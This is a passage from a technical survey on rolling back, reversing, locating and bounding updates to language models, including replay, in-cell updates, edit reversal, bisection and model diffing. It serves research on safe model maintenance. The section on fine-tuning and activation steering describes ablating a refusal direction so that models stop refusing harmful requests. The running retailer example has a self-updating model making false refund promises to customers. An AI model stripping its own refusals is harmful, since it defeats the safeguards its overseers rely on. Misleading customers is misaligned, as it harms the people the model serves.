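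On a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X also tried deleting the examples and regrouping the remaining ones to close the gaps. The final weights differed from those of the exact replay, although both runs trained on the same remaining text. "The model without Wednesday's notes" could therefore mean several different models, so the operator has to say which one it has built.

With the original positions preserved, the replay worked in every test. On Pythia 2.8B, repeating the training without deletions reproduced all 2,775,208,960 stored values and the optimizer state. When a random 5% of the examples were deleted, the replay exactly matched a separate run that gave those examples zero weight. Replays of Pythia 160M and Llama 3.2 1B were also exact. However, the two runs in each deletion test shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have caused the same error in both.

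Replaying can take as long as the original training. The Pythia 2.8B training took 3,183 seconds and the replay with deletions 3,136. When the deleted examples all came late in the training of the smaller Pythia model, the replay could start from a later checkpoint and repeat only 41% of the steps. With $m$ examples scattered at random, the expected share of the training to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

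even if the operator has a checkpoint in the ideal place. This comes to half of the training for one example and 95% for 20.

A faulty self-applied update is relatively easy to undo because its examples are together in the log. The retailer could restart from Tuesday and replay only three days. It would also have to find and delete any later notes that repeat Wednesday's mistake, and a log that records which version wrote each note would narrow the search.

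With replay, an operator making 200 updates a day could also save just one 140-gigabyte checkpoint a day and rebuild the versions in between, repeating at most 199 updates. It is unknown whether this would work for a 70-billion-weight model. Abdullah X used a single processor in each experiment and tested only one deletion request at a time. Training across many processors adds details that a replay would have to reproduce. A small adapter trained on one processor would be much closer to the tested conditions.

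### Updates that fit inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* proposes a kind of update that survives merging. Companies often distribute models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Each weight is then one of 16 values multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Suppose the available values around one weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so an update can move the weight within that interval, or cell, without changing its rounded value.

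The method trains the position of each weight inside its cell:

$$W = \hat{W} + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^{\top})$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the matrix of rounded weights, $M$ contains each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its cell, $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices like those in LoRA, $s$ is a fixed number, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The function $\tanh$ always gives a number between −1 and 1. In the example, $M$ is 0.05, so the weight stays between 0.25 and 0.35 whatever happens in training. (The actual method also leaves a small safety margin at each edge.)

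For a model with 27 billion weights, the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 gigabytes for the released file. The operator can undo the update by subtracting it. If someone has merged it into the weights, rounding the weights again with the original scales also restores the released file.

After each update, a program rounds every weight again and compares the result with the release. This check is necessary because the guarantee has failed before. The first series of updates to an 8-billion-weight model left 19,791 weights outside their cells, because the 16-bit storage format was too coarse for the smallest cells. The researchers now freeze the weights in those cells. In two series on a smaller model, one of the 1.4 billion weights left its cell, at the sixth update.

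The updates can hold a useful amount of knowledge. With them, published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models learned between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts. In one test, a 1.7-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 1.6% to 95.7% on 507 questions about subjects such as drug approvals, motor races and lottery draws. It answered all 99 lottery questions correctly. The researchers supplied the facts, so these results don't show how well a model would choose or write its own updates.

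The updates that achieved that accuracy also made the model worse at predicting unrelated passages. Its perplexity on them, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.7 to 48.3. In a three-run comparison, ordinary LoRA adapters kept separate from the base did about as well on both accuracy and perplexity. The main reason to prefer in-cell updates is therefore that the released file can still be recovered after a merge.

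The capacity of these updates is limited because each one starts where the last left the weights, usually closer to the edges of their cells. In one series, each update reduced the remaining room to about 82.5% of what it had been. The model learned 50.9% of the first batch of 500 facts, then 42.7%, 35.8% and 29.7% of the next three. If this decline continued, the model would learn about 1,460 facts over the whole series, however long it ran. The model also forgot most of the first batch. In a longer series, mixing earlier material into later training largely prevented this. The model retained 84.8% of what it had learned from the first batch, compared with 19.3% without mixing.

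The operator can make room again by rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file, called a major version. Rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the stored codes, so the operator needs a saved copy of the old file to go back. It also reduced average accuracy on four standard tests by 0.80 ± 0.24 points. That estimate comes from only five major versions in three runs, although accuracy fell in all five. Writing new facts reduced accuracy much more than rounding did. Over one full series, accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, dropped by 13.7 points.

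The researchers are explicit that validation of the released file does not transfer to the updated model, which therefore needs its own tests.

### From proposal to rollback

An operator also needs rules for when a stored version goes into use and when it comes out again. Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, built software that manages this whole cycle for small neural networks that keep learning:

1. Propose: the network learns in a working copy, while a separate committed version answers users.
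2. Test: the software scores the working copy on held-out examples, which it never uses for training.
3. Commit: the working copy replaces the committed version only if its score is strictly higher. The operator can also discard it with a reset.
4. Serve: the software can compare the committed version's score on recent examples with its score at the time of adoption, and signal when it has fallen too far.
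5. Revert: a rollback makes an earlier version active again, restored byte for byte.

In ten test runs, Xie offered the software only worthless candidates. It adopted none of them, and the final results were identical to those of runs without any candidates. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the networks in those tests had only thousands of weights. Each version keeps its own store of training examples, and the software trains every new candidate from scratch on that store. This makes every version reproducible and takes little compute at such a small scale. Retraining a large language model this way would take too much compute, so an operator would have to combine the same cycle with checkpoints, adapters or replay.

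The gate can also miss harmful changes. A new version of the retailer's model could pass by answering more delivery questions correctly, while also starting to promise false refunds. Xie assumes that the operator is honest but may be careless, because the person who teaches the network can also add the test examples. When the network studies by itself, the software prevents it from training on the held-out examples. A self-updating language model would need at least that protection, and preferably test examples from someone not involved in the training.

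*Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) uses a different gate, which checks whether an update has disturbed existing behavior. In one experiment, the researchers chose 2,560 fixed positions in reference texts. To be accepted, an update had to leave the most probable next word-piece unchanged at every position and keep the change in the other probabilities below a limit. If the system rejects an update, it restores the previous weights and optimizer state. This gate could catch damage that an average score hides, but only at the chosen positions.

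SoftModel records rollbacks but does not test the old version again before restoring it. This makes sense in an emergency, when speed matters most, but the old version may lack a later correction. If Thursday's update fixed a wrong returns address, restoring Tuesday's version brings back the wrong address. The retailer could run a short set of tests to check the old version for recently corrected errors before a rollback, or immediately afterward if the current version is doing harm.

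Large organizations also have to decide who approves a release and on what evidence. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, propose a cycle in which monitoring prompts an update, staff plan and train it, and tests compare it with earlier versions. The company then releases it in stages, with a rollback ready. For accountability, they recommend an explicit release decision under stated risk criteria, a package of test evidence, and a change log with the expected effects. They also recommend channels through which outsiders can examine the evidence and the company can learn from incidents. The records should show who approved each change and why.

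Jiang and colleagues proposed this blueprint but did not build or test it. They reviewed public documents on more than 20 existing models to see which of their other recommendations companies already follow, but they left out release and rollback, so their survey doesn't measure how common such procedures are.

Reverting can be complicated when models are built on one another. A general model may be the basis for a finance model, which in turn is the basis for a bank's customer-service model. If the general model returns to an earlier version, adapters trained on the later one may no longer fit. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) describes a design that stores much of a model's knowledge in external files. It lists what else must stay fixed for a setup to be reproducible, including the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the document memory, the search index and the rules for selecting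 output. In that design, returning to an older snapshot restores the earlier selection of files but does not undo any weight updates. Restoring only the weights causes the reverse problem. If a retailer restores Tuesday's weights but keeps Friday's search index, its system will not match the one customers used on Tuesday.

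## Experiments on whether undoing an update restores earlier behavior

Restoring a checkpoint is the simplest way to undo an update, but it also discards everything the model has learned since. Selective removal takes out one past update and keeps the later ones. Reversal without a saved original is an attempt to recover the earlier behavior from the changed weights alone. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly on small models and on changes much simpler than a day of self-training. Success with one method is weak evidence that the others will work.

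### One weight and three updates

Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. Each day's training data has a target value, and the update moves the weight halfway to that target. The targets are 4 on Tuesday, 10 on Wednesday and 0 on Thursday, so the weight goes to 2, then 6, then 3. Wednesday's update turns out to be faulty, and the operator can try to undo it in several ways:

| What the operator does | Calculation | Resulting weight |
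|---|---|---|
| Restores Tuesday's version | Load the saved value | 2, but Thursday's update is lost |
| Subtracts Wednesday's update, which was +4 | $3 - 4$ | −1 |
| Replays Thursday's training from Tuesday's version | $2 + (0 - 2)/2$ | 1 |

Subtraction and replay give different results because the size of Thursday's update depended on where it started. Moving halfway to 0 changed the weight by −3 from 6, but would have changed it by only −1 from 2. Thursday's update had therefore already cancelled 2 of the 4 that Wednesday's added, and subtracting all 4 cancels those 2 a second time. Subtraction also leaves the weight at −1, which no training on this data could produce, since the weight starts at 0 and every target lies between 0 and 10.

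In this example the operator could subtract 2, because each update halves the effect of the one before. In a neural network, the amount of Wednesday's update that remains after Thursday's varies from weight to weight and depends on Thursday's data, so the operator generally has to repeat the training to determine it.

An analyst who has only the final weight can't tell how it was reached, because a single update from 0 towards a target of 6 would also give 3. Any method of reversing a change without the original has to assume something about the change.

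### Replaying the logged data or generating it again

So far, we have assumed that Thursday's target is 0 whatever happened on Wednesday. This assumption can fail with self-applied updates, because the model that wrote Thursday's training data already contained Wednesday's update. Suppose a model with a weight of 6 writes notes with a target of 0, while a model with a weight of 2 would have written notes with a target of 8. Replaying Thursday's logged notes from Tuesday's version still gives a weight of 1, but having Tuesday's version write new notes and training it on those gives a weight of 5.

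Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Replaying the logged notes shows what the weights would be if Wednesday's training had not run and Thursday's text had stayed the same. Generating new notes shows one way the model could have developed if Wednesday's update had never happened. The difference matters if Thursday's notes on delivery times mention the false refund policy in passing. A replay would then teach the model the false policy again, even though the operator had deleted all of Wednesday's notes.

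New notes avoid this problem but create two others. Text generation is random, and reusing the old seed doesn't reproduce the old text once the model's probabilities have changed, so the operator would need several runs to separate the effect of Wednesday's update from chance. Nobody has reviewed the new notes either, so the logged approval for Thursday's update doesn't cover them. Replay seems the better choice for investigating what Wednesday's training did, because it changes only one thing. To put a clean model back into service, the operator should either generate new notes or search the old ones for traces of the error.

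A small design change can make the two procedures give the same result. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts one at a time into Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One method was distillation, in which a "teacher" model has the fact in its prompt and a "student" model without it learns to match the teacher's answers. In the main runs, the teacher was the current model, which contained every earlier fact, but in a separate experiment it was always the original model.

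When a fixed teacher writes its answers in advance, removing the second fact doesn't change the training data for the third, so replaying the data and regenerating it give the same result apart from small numerical differences. The results can differ if the teacher learns along the way, or if the student writes the practice answers, as it did in some of the runs, even with a fixed teacher. O'Neill and colleagues were studying forgetting, so their results don't measure how large this difference is. The design still gives operators a reason to let a frozen version of the model write the training data, although that version can't use anything the model has learned since.

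### Restoring the original exactly

If the operator has the original weights, the result of restoring them is hardly in doubt. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* defines a recoverability factor that expresses this as a number:

$$\mathrm{RF} = 1 - \frac{D(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{rec}})}{D(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{adapt}})}$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_{\text{adapt}}$ is the changed model, and $f_{\text{rec}}$ is the model after an attempt to undo the change. $D$ is the divergence between two models' answer probabilities, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. A factor of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no recovery.

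In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, unloading a separate set of behavior weights reduced the divergence from earlier behavior to below one millionth, a recovery factor of 1. Changing the main weights directly gave a recovery factor of 0 at every strength tested. The weakest change left a divergence of 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger one, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

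The models with directly changed weights scored 0 because they had no saved copy of their original weights, so the "reset" left their divergence unchanged. If restored from a checkpoint of those weights, they would also have scored 1, because the paper proves that identical weights give zero divergence.

### Reversing an edit when nobody saved the original

Sometimes no copy of the original weights is available, for example because an agent overwrote them or because a company downloaded a model that someone had already altered. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover a model's old answers in this situation in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025).

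They studied edits made with ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. ROME computes a column of numbers $a$ and a row of numbers $b^{\top}$ and adds their product to one matrix:

$$W' = W + ab^{\top}$$

The edit changes the whole matrix, but in a very regular pattern that must be strong enough to change the model's answer. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of such patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The researchers expected the edit to be among the strongest, so their method rebuilds the matrix without its $k$ strongest patterns. It requires no training and no knowledge of the edit.

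In GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the strongest pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). In Llama 3, a newer model from Meta, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several patterns. The researchers tested the method on 310 edits, one at a time, and compared the model's next word-piece before the edit and after the repair. With the most successful value of $k$ for each model, the results were:

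| Model | Old answer came back | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the new answer was easier than recovering the old one. In at least 13% of the Llama 3 cases, the repaired model gave neither. The score is also approximate because it is based only on the next token. Before one edit, Llama 3 completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and after the repair it continued with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both continuations begin with "for". In another case, GPT2-XL called David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player", which counts as a failure.

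Youssef and colleagues could identify the best $k$ only by comparing the repaired model with the original, which the analyst in their scenario doesn't have. This hardly matters for ROME, because the results level off after the first several patterns. It matters more for AlphaEdit, which leaves fainter traces because it is designed to disturb the model's other knowledge as little as possible. The best $k$ for AlphaEdit was 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, and the old answer came back in 81% and 64% of cases, respectively. Recovery can also be harder after many edits. When 1,000 facts had been changed at once with a third method, MEMIT, the best recovery rates ranged from 47% to 67% in the three models tested.

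The same team trained a program to infer from the altered matrix which answer an edit had inserted. It was right at least 91% of the time for ROME but less than 3% for AlphaEdit. Investigators could use such a tool when they find an unlogged edit, if the editing method leaves a strong trace.

All of these edits insert one fact per request by a known formula. A self-applied update that fine-tunes the model on hundreds of notes needn't leave any pattern among the strongest ones, so the recovery rates can't be carried over to it. On the other hand, some self-applied edits are easier to reverse than these. In one session described earlier, Fan and colleagues' model weakened by 5% what a layer wrote along a direction $u$. If the log contains $u$, the operator can compute the old matrix from the new one, up to rounding:

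$$W = W' + \tfrac{1}{19}\,uu^{\top}W'$$

The fraction is $0.05/0.95$. If the model had removed the direction completely, the denominator would be zero and no formula could recover the old values. A log entry for a direct edit should therefore record the exact operation and its numbers, and the operator should save a checkpoint before any operation that destroys information.

### Taking out some edits and keeping the others

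Deleting the strongest patterns from a matrix removes every strong edit in it, including those the operator wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried to reverse only selected edits. They made 100 edits to a model, then reversed either one edit or 50 at once, without using the original weights or any information about the edits they wanted to keep.

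The method changes only the 256 or 512 strongest patterns, multiplying each number in them by a "gate" between 0 and 1. A training program adjusts the gates until the model's answers on the selected facts resemble those of a rough reference model, the edited model with all of its strongest patterns deleted. A penalty limits the gates' effect on words other than the fact's subject. The program then rescales each pattern to its former overall size, which helped protect the edits meant to stay.

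The researchers measured success by comparing the next word-piece. A reversed edit should match the model from before the editing, and a kept edit should match the edited model. When they reversed 50 of 100 edits to facts from the CounterFact dataset, the match rates were:

| Model and editing method | 50 reversed edits | 50 kept edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 96% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 84% | 90% |
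| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 50% | 57% |

Deleting the strongest patterns would have left only 21% to 35% of the kept edits matching, so the gates do separate some edits from others. But in GPT2-XL, about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. In the retailer's case, removing the false refund policy might also remove some of Thursday's corrections, so the operator would have to retest everything it meant to keep.

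A simpler approach, which used AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back over the selected facts, did about as well as the new method in some tests. On the three ROME models in the table, it preserved more of the kept edits (85%, 94% and 91%) but reversed fewer of the selected ones in two cases. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the new method usually preserved more. Each figure for 50 reversals comes from only two runs, so small differences mean little.

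Jiang and colleagues acknowledge two limits: the reference model only approximates the original, and someone has to know which edits to reverse. An update log would identify those edits, but an operator with a good log probably also has a checkpoint, and can then replay the training without the unwanted update instead of estimating the result. Methods like this one are most useful to people who received an altered model from someone else, and they are also the least likely to have a log.

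### Behavior that comes back while the edit stays

The studies above judge a reversal by the model's answers. Inspecting the weights instead could mislead an operator, because an experiment published in August 2026 gives strong evidence that an update can remain in the weights after it stops affecting the model's behavior.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, started with five open models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They estimated the direction $d$ in each model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request, and then removed or weakened what the model's matrices write along it. In three of the models they removed it completely:

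$$W' = W - dd^{\top}W$$

Before the edit, the models refused 90% of 100 harmful requests on average, and afterward they refused 6%. The researchers then gave the edited models ordinary further training. They trained one set of copies with supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers of which roughly 0.1% are refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect. They trained another set with reinforcement learning, using a program to score the answers. The refusal rate rose only to 7%, and the edit lost 2% of its effect. The datasets and settings also differed, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference.

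The effect of fine-tuning also varied a great deal between models. SOLAR, with 10.7 billion weights, refused 60% of the requests before the edit and 4% after it. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 62%, which fully reversed the drop. Llama 3 8B kept more than half of the edit's effect after fine-tuning.

To see whether fine-tuning had simply undone the edit, the researchers calculated what share of it the later training had reversed:

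$$\text{share reversed} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^{2}}$$

$E$ is the edit's change to the weights, and $U$ is the change from later training. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the one-weight example, Wednesday's update is $E = 4$ and Thursday's is $U = -3$, so Thursday's training reversed $12/16$, or 75%, of Wednesday's update. In 20 runs with language models, later training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, even when the refusals came back completely. The amount of behavior that returned did not correlate significantly with a related measure of how much of the original weight pattern returned.

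The one-weight example can't show this effect because any later change to a single number either adds to the earlier change or cancels it. With billions of weights, training can restore refusals by changing something else. Glass and colleagues didn't identify what that was.

An operator who has logged a safety edit therefore can't confirm that it still works by finding it in the weights. Conversely, when a bad behavior stops appearing in tests, the update that caused it may still be in the weights. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, there were 54 cases in which a model learned a fact from repeated statements but failed every question about it after training on all 20 facts. Learning the fact had made a sentence stating it more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase (on a logarithmic scale) remained after the later training.

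The same experiments suggest that removing an update can change how well a model uses things it learned earlier. The researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, teaching the later facts through either a repeated statement or varied examples. Afterwards, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later training used repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when it used varied examples. How the first fact had been taught made no clear difference. If later training affects how much earlier material remains usable, removing a later update could change answers about that earlier material, so the operator should retest what the model learned before the update as well as what it learned after.

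### What a rollback leaves in place outside the weights

A deployed assistant often has a memory of past conversations and a text file that describes how it should behave. Restoring only one of these can leave much of a change in place. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description contained instructions to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, let the agent build up a memory from conversations in which users praised speed, and then restored the original description without changing the memory.

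A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a payment that looked suspicious. On a scale from 1 to 7, the decisive style scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memory, and 5.4 after the original description was back. The share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

This experiment tested memory and changed no weights, so the 68% figure does not measure how much of a weight update would survive a rollback. The figure is also based on just five tasks, with one model judging another model's answers.

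The comparison also lacks a control agent that kept the careful description throughout and stored the same conversations. One of the users' messages asked the agent to remember that speed matters more than completeness. That memory might have made the agent more decisive even if nobody had edited its description. The experiment reasonably demonstrates that memory can persist after a setting is restored, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining shift came from the edit.

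An operator who restores earlier weights must also decide what to do with the memory entries that the withdrawn versions wrote. Keeping them all may preserve the error, but deleting them all also loses customers' new addresses and open complaints. If each entry records which version wrote it, staff can review only the entries from the withdrawn versions.

Tallam also argues, without testing it, that an agent's outputs and memory can become training data for its later versions. An operator could then accidentally undo a rollback. In the one-weight example, suppose the operator restores Tuesday's value of 2 but leaves Wednesday's notes in the training data. The next update that uses them moves the weight halfway from 2 to 10, back to the 6 that the operator had just withdrawn. To prevent this, someone has to remove those notes before training resumes.

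The operator can't do this for models that belong to other people. Suppose a supplier trained its own support model on the retailer's chat transcripts from Thursday and Friday. Training on one model's writing can change another model's weights, as in the SEAL experiments, where a small model learned from notes by GPT-4.1. When the retailer restores Tuesday's version, the supplier's model keeps whatever it learned about refunds. The retailer can warn the supplier only if it has a record of who received the transcripts, and the supplier can find the affected examples only if they carry a version identifier. The supplier must then do its own selective removal, much like the organizer of a shared training project when a participant withdraws its data.

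Rolling back a model does not undo actions already taken. By the time the retailer discovers the false promise, the customer may have sent the item back or bought a replacement. Wednesday's, Thursday's and Friday's versions all contain the faulty update, so the retailer has to search the answers of all three for similar promises. Staff then have to decide whether to honor or correct those promises, and record their decisions where the restored model can read them. Otherwise, Tuesday's version has no record of what later versions told customers, and if the customer asks on Monday about the refund, it may deny that anyone offered one.

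## Tests that compare one version with the next

In the retailer's case, staff could run the customer's question through every saved version. But an operator making 200 updates a day has 1,000 versions to check after five days, so it needs a faster way to find the responsible update. It then needs a way to find what else that update changed.

### Searching for the responsible update

Programmers face the same problem when one of many code changes breaks a program, and they usually solve it by binary search, or bisection. In *Time Travel*, Wang and Hong (2025) set out the assumption behind bisection. If $P(c_i)$ is 0 when version $c_i$ behaves correctly and 1 when it shows the fault, then the sequence $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$ must contain a version $c_k$ such that $P$ is 0 for every version before $c_k$ and 1 from $c_k$ onward.

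Suppose version 0 is good and version 1,000 is bad. The operator tests version 500. If it is bad, one of the first 500 updates introduced the fault, and if it is good, one of the last 500 did. Each test halves the number of updates that could be responsible, so ten tests are enough ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$).

Testing the middle version makes sense when the operator has no reason to suspect some updates more than others, but operators often do have a reason. *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that half of the bugs in a compiler, an operating-system kernel and a database came from the most recent 0.69% of the history. An operator with an update log could also start with the updates whose training data mention refunds.

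Noisy outputs can mislead the search. If the faulty versions make the false promise in only 30% of runs, a single test of a faulty version misses the fault 70% of the time. The search then discards the half that contains the update that introduced the fault and never returns to it. Asking the question ten times per version lowers the chance of missing the fault in a faulty version to $0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%$, but the search then takes about 100 runs.

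*Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) uses probabilities to avoid ruling out updates too early. Suppose the false promise appears in 20% of runs before the responsible update and 80% after it, and each of four updates has a 25% chance of being responsible. The operator tests the version produced by the second update and gets a false promise. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to 40% for each of the first two updates and falls to 10% for each of the last two. The program repeatedly chooses the test expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and it also works when nobody knows the two rates in advance.

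Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, tested a related method on 13,600 test failures at Google. When a code change had caused the failure, the method identified it about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain bisection. Its advantage was much larger in the roughly 40% of cases where the test had failed by chance. This matters for the retailer too, because every version may occasionally make a false promise.

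Better statistics don't help if no single update is responsible. Suppose the rate of false promises rises by 0.05 percentage points with each of 1,000 updates, from 0% to 50%. An operator who counts a version as bad above 25% will blame update 500 or 501, although that update raised the rate no more than any other. Two updates can also cause a fault together. If update 200 teaches the false policy but the model avoids discussing refunds until update 700 makes it more talkative, the search leads only to update 700. And if a fault appears at version 200, disappears at 400 and returns at 800, a search that starts at version 500 will find only its return at 800.

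The operator can guard against these mistakes by first measuring the fault rate at, say, 20 evenly spaced versions. A binary search is justified if the rate makes a single sharp jump. If the rate changes gradually or jumps several times, the operator should instead retrain the model with particular updates left out, both one at a time and in combination.

### Finding out what an update changed

Unlike a code change, a weight change is hard to interpret by reading it, because it is a list of up to billions of numbers. Researchers have therefore developed "model diffing" methods, which compare two versions' outputs or internal activity to work out what fine-tuning changed.

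Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the outputs. Before choosing each token, or word-piece, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The researchers feed the same general web text to both versions and compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

for every candidate $v$ after every stretch of text $x$. They then list the candidates that most often have the largest increases. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of unrelated text.

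The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier one based on internal activity, even after the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text. Another variant groups tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, it produced one group about baking, one about coding, and one of capitalized fragments from the training documents' headings. An operator could use such a list to check whether an update taught anything missing from the log. A list with nothing unexpected would be weak reassurance, because the method found only a little more than a third of the biases deliberately planted in some models.

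Other methods compare the internal activity of the two versions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces there. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of directions in the activity of both versions. A direction that matters in only one version is a candidate for what changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues adapted the method to narrow fine-tuning and tested it on ten purpose-built cases in models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They report that it reliably isolated directions that caused the new behavior.

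Such a direction may still be an artifact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences between models come from how the dictionary was trained. Using crosscoders also means assuming that simple directions can explain the difference, which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) questions for models that have learned to reason at length. Even a real feature may reflect the new data and not the new weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control in which researchers run both the old and new data through both models and keep only features that appear when the new model processes the new data.

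An operator may be able to start by having a language model describe the differences between two versions' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on internal features and usually gave more abstract descriptions.

### Declaring an update's scope before training

Model diffing describes a change but doesn't bound its extent. Before approving an update about refunds, the retailer wants to know how often it changes answers about anything else. Usama and Qadir (2026) developed a test for this in *Where Did the Update Go?*, partly because regulators increasingly accept changes that developers declare in advance. The paper is a November 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

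The test has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down the declared scope $E$, the set of inputs on which the update is supposed to change decisions. It can be a rule or a description in words that a fixed model applies.
2. The developer publishes a fingerprint of that definition, so that nobody can alter it later without detection.
3. After training, the operator runs the old version $f_0$ and the new version $f_1$ on the same traffic.
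4. The operator counts the inputs outside the scope on which the two versions make different decisions.

The leakage is the share of out-of-scope inputs with a changed decision:

$$\lambda(E) = P\big(d_{f_0}(x) \neq d_{f_1}(x) \,\big|\, x \notin E\big)$$

Here $d_f(x)$ is the decision of model $f$ on input $x$. Suppose the retailer tests 10,000 questions, of which 1,000 are about refunds and therefore in scope. The update changes 300 decisions about refunds and 450 about other subjects. The leakage is $450/9{,}000 = 5\%$, while $300/750 = 40\%$ of the changed decisions are in scope. The test only compares the two versions, so it doesn't require correct answers, and it counts even an improvement outside the scope as leakage.

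The developer has to set the scope first. Otherwise, it could define the scope as exactly those inputs whose decisions changed, and every update would have zero leakage. A scope that covers all inputs also guarantees zero leakage, so the developer has to report what share of traffic the scope covers.

Measures of total change, such as Nagaraj's divergence, can't replace this test. A useful update should change some decisions, so a limit on total change either blocks it or is loose enough to allow unwanted changes.

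### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir tested six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, news and general knowledge. They treated the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's decision. The researchers chose the training data, so none of the updates was self-applied.

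Three of the updates used LoRA adapters and about 2,000 examples each. One taught medical questions and one legal questions. The third taught a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. In the two main models, the first training run of each gave these results:

| Model and update | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Share of all changes in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
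| Qwen 7B, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama 8B, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Overall, such updates kept only about 7% to 36% of the decisions they changed within their declared scope.

Average accuracy can rise even when an update breaks answers that customers relied on. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy by 1.1 points on decisions outside medicine, but it changed 9.9% of them. About 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

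The policy update leaked in part because "Business" was option C in every training example, which the update's description did not indicate. More than 80% of the out-of-scope decisions that changed went to C, so the models had partly learned to prefer that letter. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% in Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% in Llama.

Only about 2% of the changes from a fourth update, which taught 400 false facts, were in scope. Every training example rewarded an answer that the model had treated as false, so it learned to always avoid the answer it would otherwise have chosen. Qwen's accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing. A self-updating model could learn a similar shortcut from its own notes if they all share an accidental pattern.

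Leakage closely followed the divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities on out-of-scope questions. Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that both measures rank the variants identically. Part of the connection is mathematical. If $g$ is the gap between the probabilities of the old model's top two options, the answer can change only if the divergence on that question is at least $g^2/2$. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the minimum divergence is 0.045. With 0.46 and 0.44, the minimum is 0.0002, so a tiny shift can change the answer.

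The declared scope barely predicted which other decisions would change. A short pilot training run predicted these changes much better, and an operator could use one to choose which subjects to test most heavily.

### Anchoring the new version to the old one

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by "anchoring" each update to the old model's decisions. During training, the new model also sees unlabeled questions in the same format as real traffic, and a penalty discourages it from departing from the old model's probabilities:

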